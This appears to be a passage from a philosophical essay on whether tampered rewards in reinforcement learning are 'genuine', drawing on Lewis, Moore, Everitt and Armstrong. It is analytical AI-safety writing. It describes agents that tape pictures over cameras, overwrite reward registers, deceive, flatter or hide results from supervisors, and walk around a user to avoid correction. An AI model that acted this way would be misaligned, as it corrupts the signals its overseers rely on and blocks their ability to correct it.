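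In *Marshall and Parsons on 'Intrinsic'*, Langton and Lewis (2001) reply that the property of there being a cube is disjunctive. They rewrite it as "being a cube, or a non-cube accompanied by a cube" and argue that joining unrelated properties always produces a less natural one. Marshall, in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness*, is not persuaded. If a property is more natural when its shortest definition in basic terms is shorter, then being accompanied by a cube is probably less natural than there being a cube, since its definition must add that the cube is something else. Marshall also gives a harder example, the property of having a part that is one metre away from something. A long table can have this property because of two of its own parts, and a small stone because of a neighbouring stone. He thinks there is little hope of excluding such cases by adding conditions about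 what is possible.

### Two other distinctions with similar names

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse two questions about value. One is whether a thing is valued for its own sake (final value) or as a means to something else (instrumental value). The other is whether its value comes from its own nature (intrinsic value) or from elsewhere (extrinsic value). The designers of the grid treat the reward signal as a means of getting diamonds delivered, while an agent built to maximise reward treats it as an end. Neither fact settles whether the signal has intrinsic value.

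Psychologists use "intrinsic reward" for the satisfaction that comes from an activity itself, such as the pleasure of solving a puzzle, and "extrinsic reward" for things such as pay and praise. In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is usually one that the agent's own program generates, such as a bonus for discovering something new, while an extrinsic reward comes from the task. Because these terms describe a reward's source, being an "intrinsic reward" is an extrinsic property in Lewis's sense, since an exactly similar signal could have come from the task. An internal source also does not protect a reward from tampering, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent scored itself and still used the delusion box.

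### The duplication argument

The argument that genuineness is extrinsic has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The signals that Delia and Tim receive are duplicates.
2. Duplicates share all their intrinsic properties.
3. Delia's signal is genuine and Tim's is not.
4. Therefore, being genuine is not an intrinsic property of a signal.

"Signal" here has to mean a particular physical thing, such as the pattern of charge in the register that holds the reward, because the number 1 is the same number for Delia and Tim. Strictly speaking, the first premise is false of any actual pair of signals, since two real registers are never alike down to the last electron. But an extrinsic property is one that could differ between possible duplicates, so the argument only requires that a genuine signal could have had a tampered duplicate. It surely could, because whatever charge the register holds after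 the camera sees a diamond, it could also hold after the camera sees a picture.

The argument also treats the past as part of a signal's surroundings. Vallentyne's *Intrinsic Properties Defined* says explicitly that whether a thing has an intrinsic property at a given time depends only on what the thing is like at that time, not on other objects or times. The trip to the tile with the pictures is in the past when the reward arrives, so it is outside the signal, just as the diamond is.

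Being a reward signal is already an extrinsic property, because a pattern of charge is not a reward until a learning algorithm reads it. Ordinary words often have hidden conditions like this. In an example Weatherson takes from Theodore Sider, a large part of a rock is not itself a rock, but it would be one if the rest were gone, so whether something is a rock depends partly on its surroundings. Someone could object that the argument therefore compares the wrong things. But Delia's signal and Tim's both feed a learning algorithm, so the difference between them has to lie in some other part of their surroundings.

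Disputes over how to define "intrinsic" hardly affect the second premise. The cube example shows that a definition can classify an extrinsic property as intrinsic, but the argument relies on the converse principle. It assumes that if duplicates differ in a property, the property is not intrinsic. The well-known exception is a property like being Obama. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is intrinsic on a common understanding of the word, since it concerns only Obama and his parts, yet a perfect duplicate of Obama would lack it. Genuineness does not fall under this exception, because it doesn't depend on which particular register holds the reward.

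The remaining claim is that only one of the signals is genuine. A sceptic could object that a reward is just a number and can't be genuine or false about anything, but would then have to give up the notion of intended reward, and therefore the idea that either agent did the task better.

The same reasoning applies to being tampered. Weatherson points out that if a property is intrinsic, so is its negation, since whatever settles whether a thing has the property also settles whether it lacks it. So if being genuine is extrinsic, not being genuine is extrinsic too. The distinction therefore doesn't separate genuine rewards from tampered ones, but it does imply that an investigator has to look outside the register to find out whether a reward is genuine.

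### Moore's principle

The duplication argument is about what the signals are, so it needs a principle from the English philosopher G. E. Moore to reach a conclusion about their value. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) defines a kind of value as intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He takes this to mean that the same thing cannot have such value at one time or in one set of circumstances and lack it in another, and that anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree.

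Adding this principle to the argument gives two more steps.

5. A thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties.
6. Therefore, Delia's signal and Tim's have the same intrinsic value.

Moore's first clause needs adjusting before it can apply to a register, whose contents can change from 0 to 1. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) allows a thing's intrinsic value to depend on internal properties it could lose, such as a ship's colour. On this reading, the register's intrinsic value could change when its contents change, but not merely because someone taped a picture to a camera across the room.

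The conclusion is only that the two signals have equal intrinsic value, and that value is presumably zero, since hardly anyone thinks that a pattern of charge in a register is good in itself. The signals could still differ in other kinds of value. Francescotti discusses an example from Carrie Figdor in which Falstaff is witty in himself, while Prince Hal is witty only in the company of other witty people. Francescotti makes the same point about value in *Intrinsic/Extrinsic*, where some things can be valuable because of what they are like and others because of their consequences. A single thing can also be valuable in both ways.

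Moore also warns against confusing "intrinsic" with "objective". Suppose "type A is better than type B" means only that evolution tends to increase the numbers of A and reduce those of B. Whether A is better is then objective, because no one's feelings can alter it, but it isn't intrinsic, because the same B might do better in another climate. Genuineness can likewise be extrinsic without depending on anyone's opinion, since whether there is a diamond in the goal area is a fact about the grid.

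Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that Jonathan Dancy, a critic of the principle, distinguishes the features that make a thing valuable from the conditions that allow them to do so. Some of these conditions may lie outside the thing even if all the features lie within it. On this view, someone could say that a reward of 1 is good because it is a 1, and that tampering stops this feature from making it good. A genuine 1 and a tampered 1 would then differ in intrinsic value even though they are duplicates. This is the desired result, but it is hard to see why a 1 would be good if not for what it indicates.

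### Final value without intrinsic value

Someone who thinks Delia's signal is better than Tim's can accept Moore's principle but deny that it covers everything good for its own sake. Korsgaard takes this position, challenging Moore's view that what is good for its own sake is good independently of anyone's interest, and defending Kant's view that rational choice can make a thing good. If the designers care about signals that follow real diamonds but not signals that follow pictures, their interest might make only Delia's signal good.

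Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this confuses the features for which a thing is valuable with whatever makes those features matter. In chess, for comparison, whether a move is allowed depends on the move and the position on the board, although the rules themselves rest on human conventions. Likewise, the designers might value every 1 simply for being a 1. The source of the value would then lie outside the signals, in the designers' attitude, but Delia's signal and Tim's would still be equally valuable. To separate the two signals, the designers must value a signal for some feature that only Delia's has, and by the duplication argument any such feature is extrinsic.

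Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill argue that things can have final value because of their extrinsic properties. People value objects for being unique or rare, even when those objects are neither useful nor part of a larger valuable whole. O'Neill adds the example of wilderness that no human has touched. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention original works of art, as opposed to copies, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. In each case, an exact duplicate with a different history would not have the same value.

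Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that an admirer of Diana doesn't value her dress simply as something useful for a purpose. An obvious objection is that the dress is only a means to a connection with someone its owner admires, and that the owner values this connection for its own sake. They answer that a wish for the connection may well explain why people came to value the dress, but it doesn't follow that people value the dress as a tool.

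Their answer is convincing for the dress but much less so for a reward signal. A runner may treasure the medal from a race she won and refuse to exchange it for an exact copy. The designers of the grid have no such attachment to the 1 in Delia's register, and would exchange it for any other reliable record that the diamond had arrived. They value it as a means, which is enough to justify treating the two signals differently, because a true report is more useful than a false one to someone who wants diamonds. Moore's principle concerns intrinsic value, not usefulness, so the designers can accept that the two signals are equal in intrinsic value and still discard Tim's.

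Final value matters more if the recipient can care about a reward as the runner cares about her medal. A person may want praise to be deserved, and not only because deserved praise is a better guide to future conduct. If final value can depend on extrinsic properties, then for such a person deserved praise can be better in its own right than the same words won by deceit.

### A larger bearer of value

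Another way to preserve a difference in value is to assign the value to a larger whole. Lewis says that a statement ascribing an extrinsic property to a thing may be entirely about a larger whole that includes it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count relations between a thing's own parts among its internal properties, so having four seats is internal to a car. Similarly, if the whole consists of the diamond in the goal area, the camera, the program and the signal, then the신호's accurate report of a real diamond is internal to it. Tim's situation contains no whole of this kind, so what it does contain is not a duplicate of Delia's whole. Moore's principle therefore allows Delia's whole to be better in itself than Tim's.

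This solution is neat, and it doesn't require final value to rest on anything extrinsic. But the value of the whole may come entirely from one part. Suppose Delia delivers her diamond while the program is switched off, so that no signal arrives. If the result is just as good, apart from the signal's usefulness, then all the value came from the diamond. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention a view of Bengt Brülde's on which a whole can be valuable for its own sake even though its value derives from its parts. If that is the case here, comparing the wholes confirms only that a diamond is better than a picture of one.

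A defender could answer that the parts are worth more together. A runner's win and the crowd's applause for it may be better than the same win unnoticed plus the same applause given to a cheater. This is plausible for people, but in the grid the defender would need some reason to think that a correct entry in a register makes the world better apart from its uses.

It is also hard to say how much the whole should include. It has to include the designers, because whether the program is scoring correctly depends on what they meant. Some tampering also leaves no mark on the parts one would naturally list. If an agent avoids a user who would have corrected its program, the tiles, the program and the rewards may be exactly as they would have been if the user had been away. To tell the two situations apart, the whole must include the user and what the user would have done. Absences are a general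 problem for explaining extrinsic properties in terms of relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of not being within a mile of a rhododendron, which is extrinsic although it need not involve a relation to anything that exists. Not having been interfered with is the same sort of property.

Even a well-chosen whole doesn't by itself help the learning algorithm, which receives the signal and not the diamond. The algorithm can respond to that whole only if it receives some information about it.

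### How the boundary changes the answer

The duplication argument gives different results for different boundaries, since a property can be extrinsic to a part and intrinsic to a larger whole. Four cases show how much the choice of boundary matters. In the first, the program computes 0 and the agent overwrites the register with a 1. In the second, the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to the camera, as Tim did. In the third, the agent deceives its supervisor into believing that it has delivered a diamond, and the supervisor awards a 1. In the fourth, someone else tampers without the agent's knowledge. This last case is not strictly reward tampering, since the agent does nothing improper, but the resulting reward is no more genuine than Tim's.

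Each case has an honest counterpart in which the agent delivers a real diamond and receives the same reward of 1. The table shows how the two differ when the reward arrives. Each boundary encloses the previous one, so each entry lists only what the wider boundary adds.

| Case | The number in the register | The agent with its memory | The agent with its reward process | The wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
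| The agent overwrites the register | No difference | A difference if the agent retains a trace of the act | The program computed 0 but the register holds 1 | No diamond |
| The agent tapes the camera | No difference | A difference if the agent retains a trace of the act | A picture is on the lens | No diamond |
| The agent deceives the supervisor | No difference | A difference if the agent retains a trace of the act | Possibly nothing | No diamond |
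| A third party tampers, unknown to the agent | No difference | No difference | A difference if the third party altered the process | No diamond |

Whether genuine and tampered reward leave the agent itself in different states depends on what the agent retains. If it logs its actions, the log will include the trip to the tile with the pictures. Even without a log, an agent that learns from the reward may assign that tile a higher value. If the agent neither logs its actions nor learns any more, its internal state may be the same whether it taped a lens or pushed a diamond. If a third party does the tampering, even an agent with a perfect memory is internally identical to one that received genuine reward. Similarly, a person in an experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies convincing false experiences, may be internally identical to someone who is really living that life.

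The deceived supervisor is the least obvious entry. The supervisor is part of the reward process, and drugging or bribing the supervisor would change that part, as the tape changes the camera. Deception need not, because a supervisor who falsely believes that the diamond has arrived can be in the same state as one who believes it truly. Lewis's example of thinking of Vienna suggests the stronger claim that even what a person is thinking about can depend on the outside world. Philosophers disagree about this claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, individualists hold that the content of a person's thoughts depends only on the person's intrinsic properties, a view that Tyler Burge attacks. The dispute makes no difference for the supervisor, because on either view, whether a belief about a diamond is true depends on the diamond.

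Small changes in the method of tampering can change which boundary a case falls within. Taping a picture to the lens changes the reward process, while propping a photograph a foot in front of the camera changes only the room. The same distinction applies when a third party reprograms the scoring system or puts a glass diamond in the goal area. The timing of the update also matters. If the learning algorithm uses the rewards only at the end of an episode, Tim can collect his reward and then add pictures until they all fall off the lens. The camera is then unmarked when the update happens, so a boundary that includes only the present misses the tampering unless Tim or some record retains a trace.

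Under Moore's principle, Delia's number and Tim's number must have equal intrinsic value, but Delia and Tim themselves need not if Tim remembers what he did. Someone who thinks deceit is bad in itself can hold that Tim is in a worse state than Delia without mentioning the missing diamond. That person could not say the same of an agent fooled by a third party, since that agent has done nothing wrong and is in the same state as an honest one.

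No fact about reward signals determines the right boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic properties, and which boundary is useful depends on the purpose. An auditor with access to the camera and the program can look for differences anywhere in the reward process, whereas a learning algorithm that receives only the register's value has no difference to detect.

### Arriving on a Tuesday

The argument that showed genuineness to be extrinsic also shows that arriving on a Tuesday is extrinsic. Suppose Delia's reward arrived on a Tuesday. A duplicate of her signal could have arrived on a Wednesday, and duplicates share all their intrinsic properties. The same argument works for being the hundredth reward of the day or arriving within three miles of Carfax. Nobody would design a training method that gave extra weight to rewards that arrive on Tuesdays, so a property can be extrinsic without being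 relevant to training.

The view that final value can rest on extrinsic properties also leaves open which of those properties matter. It allows Diana's dress to be valuable because Diana owned it, but it doesn't explain why her ownership matters when the wardrobe's location does not. Assigning the value to a larger whole doesn't help either, since a whole that includes the calendar is as easy to construct as one that includes the diamond.

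To justify discounting Tim's reward, one has to name the relation that Delia's reward has and his lacks, and explain why it matters. The relation might be that a diamond caused the signal, that the signal would have been different without a diamond, or that the reward process was working as its designers intended. All three hold for Delia's reward and none holds for Tim's. But some can hold without the others when the agent has flipped the program's settings and then delivers a real diamond. The diamond causes the reward and the amount is correct, but the program is no longer the one the designers intended.

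## Which relation to the world makes a reward genuine

Four relations are plausible candidates for what a genuine reward has and a tampered one lacks. Each can serve as a test.

1. Conditions test: a reward is genuine if it arose while the conditions that its designers assumed still held.
2. Channel test: a reward is genuine unless the agent got it by seizing a narrow channel of measurement instead of pursuing the goal.
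3. Function test: a reward is genuine if the signal reports what its mechanism has the function of reporting.
4. Dependence test: a reward is genuine if the signal would have been different had the agent not done the task.

The conditions test adapts Everitt and colleagues' account of tampering. In their model, the conditions are a set of permitted state-action pairs, and an agent tampers when it changes the reward program by making one of the conditions fail. A standard MDP contains no such set, so two people could agree on every state, transition and reward in the grid with the special tiles and still disagree about whether the agent had tampered.

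Stuart Armstrong proposed the channel test in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) and published a fuller definition the same year. Under the fuller definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel that should measure some implicit goal, instead of moving towards that goal, and the channel then fails to measure it. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere.

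The function test draws on philosophical theories of how one thing can represent another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why a mental state doesn't simply represent whatever causes it. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat. If beliefs of that kind represented whatever causes them, hers would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would not be mistaken. In the same way, Tim's reward would correctly represent "a diamond or a picture of one".

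Fred Dretske's remedy starts from indication. A signal indicates a diamond only if there is a diamond and, given the signal and the right background conditions, the probability of a diamond is 1. A signal therefore cannot indicate a falsehood, but it can have the function of indicating a diamond and fail to perform it, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Many philosophers hold that the function of a living thing's part is whatever natural selection favoured it for. An artifact's function plausibly comes from its designer or user. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) also allows an item to derive its function from the device that produces it. This suits reward signals, because an existing process produces each new signal.

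Everitt and colleagues use something like the dependence test to define the relation between the world and a reading. They loosely define it as how intervening on a relevant feature of the world would affect the reading a step later. If someone takes the diamond out of the goal area and the picture stays the same, the camera isn't tracking the diamond.

The table applies the tests to eight cases, each of which ends with a high reward.

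| Case | Conditions | Channel | Function | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent builds small domes over barometers and pumps in air | Not genuine | Not genuine | Genuine for each barometer, not for the whole network | Not genuine, unless the readings still vary with the air outside |
| The agent raises air pressure by filling the atmosphere with CO₂ | Unclear | Genuine | Genuine if the function is to report pressure | Genuine if the task is to raise pressure |
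| The agent tricks an inspector whose honest verdict the lab wants | Not genuine | Not genuine | Not genuine | Not genuine |
| The agent tricks an inspector whom the lab wants to get rid of | Genuine | Genuine | Depends on whether the lab's present use sets the function | Genuine |
| A sensor sticks at a high reading by itself | Not genuine | Genuine | Not genuine | Not genuine |
| The agent repairs a broken sensor | Not genuine if the agent had to keep away from it | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
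| The agent persuades a supervisor with true reasons | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine | Depends on what the agent would have said about bad work |
| The agent misleads a supervisor about bad work | Not genuine | Not genuine | Not genuine | Not genuine |

### Domes and carbon dioxide

Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure, as measured by barometers around the world. The AI builds a small dome over each barometer and pumps in extra air. Every barometer correctly measures the pressure of the air around it, but the reward is not genuine. The function test therefore gives the right answer only if it is applied to the whole network, whose function is to report atmospheric pressure.

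The book chapter *Teleosemantics* suggests a way to choose between functions. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and listeners respond by running up trees, looking up or looking down. The chapter follows Millikan in distinguishing the producer of a call from its consumer, and holds that the consumer's behaviour determines what the call represents. A leopard call is true when running up a tree would help the monkey survive. The consumer of a reward signal is the learning algorithm, which responds to a high reward by strengthening the behaviour that led to it. That response is appropriate only if the designers wanted the behaviour, so a high reward for building domes is false even if the barometers work well.

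The dependence test can fail to detect the domes. If the pressure outside is 1,000 hectopascals and the pumps always add 50, the barometers read 1,050. If the pressure outside were 990, they would read 1,040. The readings still depend on the atmosphere, but they are 50 hectopascals too high. The test therefore has to require that the readings be correct, as well as that they change with the pressure outside.

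Under the channel test, putting a small dome over one barometer is clearly wireheading, while enclosing the planet in a single dome clearly isn't, because the AI has then raised the pressure of the air that people live in. No particular size marks the change as the domes grow and merge, and Armstrong accepts that some cases will be ambiguous. How narrow a channel is also depends on the goal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent increased its score by circling and hitting the same targets without completing the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, since hitting targets is a large part of what the game offers. A similar loop in SimCity would look more like wireheading, because the score there should reflect the running of a whole city.

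Now suppose the AI raises the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. The barometers are untouched and the pressure really is higher, but the designers wanted higher pressure so that people could enjoy better weather. Under the channel test, this isn't wireheading, because the manipulation is on the same scale as the goal. The conditions test is inconclusive. The designers surely assumed the air would stay breathable, but if every such assumption counts as a condition, then any badly specified reward violates a condition, and gaming becomes a form of tampering. The conditions must concern only the reward process if the test is to distinguish gaming from tampering.

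The function test gives different results for the producer and the consumer. The barometers measure the pressure correctly, while the learning algorithm strengthens a disastrous plan. It seems most useful to say that the reward is a genuine report of the pressure, and that pressure was the wrong thing to reward. The designers then know to change the goal and keep the barometers.

### Broken and repaired sensors

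If a barometer sticks at a high reading, no agent has tampered with anything, but the reward still isn't genuine. The channel test doesn't cover this case because it concerns only what the agent did. It identifies one way a reward can fail to be genuine, but doesn't define a genuine reward. On the function test, the barometer has malfunctioned, even if the pressure happens to be high when it sticks. The reading is then correct by luck, but it doesn't indicate the pressure in Dretske's sense, since it would have been the same on any other day.

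The result of the conditions test depends on how much error the designers allowed for. Suppose they knew that the instrument gives a false high reading once in 10,000 readings and accepted that error rate. When a false reading occurs, all their assumptions still hold, so the reward passes the test.

The opposite problem arises when tampering repairs the reward signal. In the grid with the special tiles, an agent that steps once on each of them corrects both of the program's wrong settings, just as visiting the user would. This breaks the condition that the agent stay off those tiles, so it counts as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition. But every observed reward from then on equals the intended reward and passes the other three tests.

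The designers may still have good reason to forbid such repairs, because an agent that can correct a setting can also corrupt it, and they may be unable to tell which it has done. This risk doesn't make the rewards that follow a repair false.

### Whether genuineness depends on what we want

In an example from Armstrong, an AI's reward depends entirely on a button that a person presses if the AI seems to be behaving well. The AI tricks the person into pressing it. If the lab invited this person to help test the AI, this is clearly wireheading. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the lab wants the button pressed so that he will leave, the same software is doing what the lab wants when it plays the same trick. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category and can be defined only relative to a goal.

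Some commenters on the essay wanted to go further, and others looked for a definition that didn't mention goals. Gordon Seidoh Worley argued that no particular value is special. In his example, someone who takes heroin may know what it does and choose it because he wants to feel good. From his own point of view he is getting what he wants, and it looks like wireheading only to someone who judges his values by another standard, such as evolution's. Armstrong mostly agreed, but he pointed out that addicts can at other moments prefer not to have heroin. He admitted to a milder addiction to the news, and to doing things that he knew before, during and after he didn't want to do. If so, a person can fall short of his own standard without anyone applying an outside one.

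Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that an agent wireheads when it modifies itself so that its reward function is stuck at the maximum and insensitive to the outside world. Armstrong replied that this definition still requires an assumption about goals, namely that we don't want the reward function stuck at the maximum. The reward function is part of the world, and someone could want it in that state. Tom Everitt asked whether wireheading depends on an observer's stance, as being an agent might. Armstrong thought the two were somewhat analogous and referred to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we treat something as an agent by adopting a certain stance towards it.

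Armstrong's example shows that genuineness is relative to a goal, but that doesn't make it subjective. In a familiar philosophical example, a vending machine built to accept US quarters is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size, weight and metal. Accepting the Panamanian coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but in Panama the mistake is accepting a US quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Still, once we know which coins the machine is there to accept, its owner's opinion of a coin doesn't affect whether accepting it is a mistake.

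Similarly, the lab can choose its goal, but deciding that a tricked inspector's press is a reliable sign of good behaviour doesn't make it one. The inspector's agency has its own goal, which is to find out how the AI behaves. The AI has tampered with its reward relative to the agency's goal, but not relative to the lab's. People who argue about whether it tampered have probably not said whose goal they mean.

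The function test has more difficulty with changes of goal. Natural selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function, so some philosophers hold that recent selection determines what a part is for. This rule would be dangerous for a reward program trained on human ratings. If an agent corrupted the ratings for a year, and each round of training kept the settings that best fit them, the program would end up doing what recent selection favoured it for. Under this rule, its rewards would count as genuine again. The designers' original purpose should therefore take precedence until they freely adopt a new one.

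On any such account, whether a reward signal is genuine depends partly on the past. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that theories of this kind are controversial because they imply that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. This is less surprising for reward signals, since the duplication argument already shows that the present signal alone can't determine whether it is genuine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories regard functions as descriptive, so a signal's function doesn't imply what anyone should do without a further premise. If the designers have a harmful goal and a reliable reward process, genuine rewards will train the agent to do harm.

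### Persuading the supervisor

A reward is harder to assess when it depends on a supervisor who can change her mind than when it depends on a barometer. Suppose she gives a reward of 1 when she is convinced that a report is accurate, and the agent may argue its case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as a process with transparent goals, in which evidence persuades a person only if it withstands her scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens her capacity to reason. On this account, an agent that shows her the source of every figure has persuaded her legitimately.

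The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but reports that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines the idea that manipulation bypasses rationality and finds it both too narrow and too broad. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anyone's reason. People also often believe what they are told without conscious reasoning, yet telling them things is unlikely to be manipulation.

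Suppose the agent ran ten checks on the report, only two succeeded, and it shows the supervisor just those two. Everything she sees is true, and she may reason soundly from it, so the agent hasn't obviously bypassed her reason. But she lacks full awareness, and the case for the report would no longer hold up if she asked about the other eight checks. If the designers assumed that the agent wouldn't hide results, the reward fails all four tests.

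The tests disagree if the report is accurate but the agent wins her over with flattery. The reward has the right value. On Armstrong's definition, the agent hasn't wireheaded, because manipulating her didn't replace doing the task. On the dependence test, the reward isn't genuine, because the flattery would have worked on a bad report too. A designer should probably use the dependence test here, since training on this reward would reinforce the flattery along with the good work.

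The dependence test can give the wrong result when an agent has a backup plan. Suppose Delia keeps a picture of a diamond ready in case the real one gets stuck. It doesn't, and she pushes it into the goal area, where the camera records it. Had she failed, she would have used the picture and still received a reward of 1, so her reward fails the test even though she never touched the camera. The version of the test that uses an intervention handles this case better. If someone removes the diamond after she has acted and changes nothing else, the camera shows an empty goal area, so her reward passes.

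But that version goes wrong when a supervisor relies on honest testimony. Suppose an agent finishes a job that the supervisor can't inspect and truthfully tells her so. If we imagine the job undone but hold the agent's words fixed, she still gives a reward of 1, so the reward fails the test. The original version gives the better answer here, because an honest agent that hadn't finished would have said so. Whether to hold the agent's behaviour fixed depends on whether its report is a legitimate part of the reward process. We can't determine that from facts about dependence; we have to know how the designers expected the process to work.

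This suggests combining the tests. A reward is genuine relative to a goal if it has the value the goal calls for, and has it because the process tracked the goal in a way the designers relied on or would have accepted. The stuck barometer, the domes and the flattered supervisor fail this test, while the repaired program and the honest report pass. People can still disagree about what the designers relied on or would have accepted, especially when persuasion is involved. The test also makes genuineness depend partly on history, since a reward can have the right value but have come about in the wrong way.

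### Rewards that ignore how an outcome came about

Many reward functions take no account of history. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study reward functions that assign a number to each outcome, regardless of the policy that produced it. They contrast these with objectives that evaluate an agent's actions directly, such as training it to imitate a person. In their model, the designers' true preferences are a reward function $r^*$, and an agent that knows its environment maximises an imperfect substitute, $\hat r$. Their main theorem gives the least information that $\hat r$ must contain about $r^*$ if the agent is to perform safely:

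$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{\bar p}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V_+)\big).$$

The left side measures this information in bits. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest performance that counts as safe, and $\bar V_+$ is the best a capable agent could be expected to achieve by maximising a reward function unrelated to the designers' preferences, with bad outcomes counted as zero. $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two biased coins are if their chances of landing heads are $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V_+$. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and $\bar p$ is the largest of these probabilities. In a complicated world, any exact outcome is hard to guarantee, so $\bar p$ is small and the bound is high. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V_+$ is 0.01 and $\bar p$ is one in a million, the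 designers have to convey at least 2.3 million bits.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that a world with 100 diamonds is good would then reveal nothing about a world with 101. Real preferences are much more regular, so the figure is not an estimate for any actual system. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes even a small amount of information about $r^*$ useful.

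This result does not prove that a safe reward has to take history into account. In the model, both the reward functions and the designers' true preferences ignore history, and the danger comes from a mistaken ranking of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues do not compare their reward functions with ones that depend on how an outcome came about.

A reward function that depends only on the outcome gives the same reward to any two episodes that end in the same outcome, so it cannot give the honest one a higher reward. How serious this is depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome includes the contents of the goal area, Delia's differs from Tim's. But suppose Tim tapes a picture to the lens, collects some rewards, removes the tape and then pushes in the real diamond. If the outcome is only the final state of the grid, his episode may have the same outcome as an honest one. A complete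 record of the episode would include the tape, so if that record is part of the outcome, a reward function can penalise the tape while still depending only on the outcome.

Everitt and colleagues show that a full record of actions and observations is enough in principle to remove the incentive for input tampering. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function with access to the record can reward the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In the grid with the vulnerable camera, the agent would be rewarded only for pushing the real diamond straight into the goal area and stopping. They concede that such a reward function has little practical use, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier. A useful one would have to identify legitimate work in histories that nobody had anticipated, which requires distinguishing a normal turn of the camera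 from an improper one. Even then, it wouldn't prevent reward function tampering in general, because once the agent has installed a new reward program, the old one no longer determines the reward.

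## Agents that judge outcomes instead of future signals

An agent gains from tampering with its reward program only if it judges plans by the rewards that the altered program will give. Designers can instead have the agent judge plans by the program it has when it chooses, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. They think the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this. He needed it for Gödel machines, hypothetical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. Daniel Dewey, Orseau and Ring discussed the idea later.

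### Scoring plans with the present program

At time $k$, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step. The new agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Changing only the subscript removes the reason to tamper. In the grid with the special tiles, the initial program gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Suppose the agent can either flip the diamond setting and then bring in one diamond and one rock, or bring in the rock alone. The standard agent expects a reward of 2 per step from the first plan and 1 from the second, so it flips the setting. The new agent scores both plans with the initial program, which gives 0 and 1, so it leaves the setting alone. It can't gain by changing $\Theta_k$ either, because those settings were already in place when it chose.

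The agent repeats this calculation at every step, using whatever program it has by then. If the user corrects the settings halfway through, an agent that has been pushing rocks into the goal area may start clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to handle this time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent foresees that a later program will govern its later choices. It works backwards from the last step, finding what it would do at each step under each possible program. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present program would govern all its future choices, even though the program may change.

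The table compares these agents in a grid with one diamond and one rock to gather. It shows the reward per step once the agent has finished.

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers both objects | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the special tiles, and gathers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user, who corrects the program, and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

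The TI-considering agent does worst by the designers' standard. It predicts that meeting the user would lead it to gather diamonds, which its present program penalises, so it tampers by walking around the user. The design removes the incentive to install a more generous program, but the agent still has an incentive to protect a wrong one.

Hibbard proves a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent will never replace its utility function if it changes its policy only for a strict gain, its discount factor stays constant, and its environment can neither read nor alter its program. The result holds whether or not the utility function is a good one.

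The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of the layout. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting square, and the agent has no reason to walk around it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather the rock. It would also step on any special tile on its shortest route. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions this risk in its summary of an earlier paper by Everitt and other co-authors, in which an "ignorant" agent may modify itself out of indifference.

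The choice between a TI-considering and a TI-ignoring agent depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental damage to the program or about being unable to change it. They may make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that two standard learning algorithms differ here. Some variants of SARSA, which updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering. Q-learning, which uses the action that currently looks best, may be TI-ignoring.

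### Conditions on the reward program

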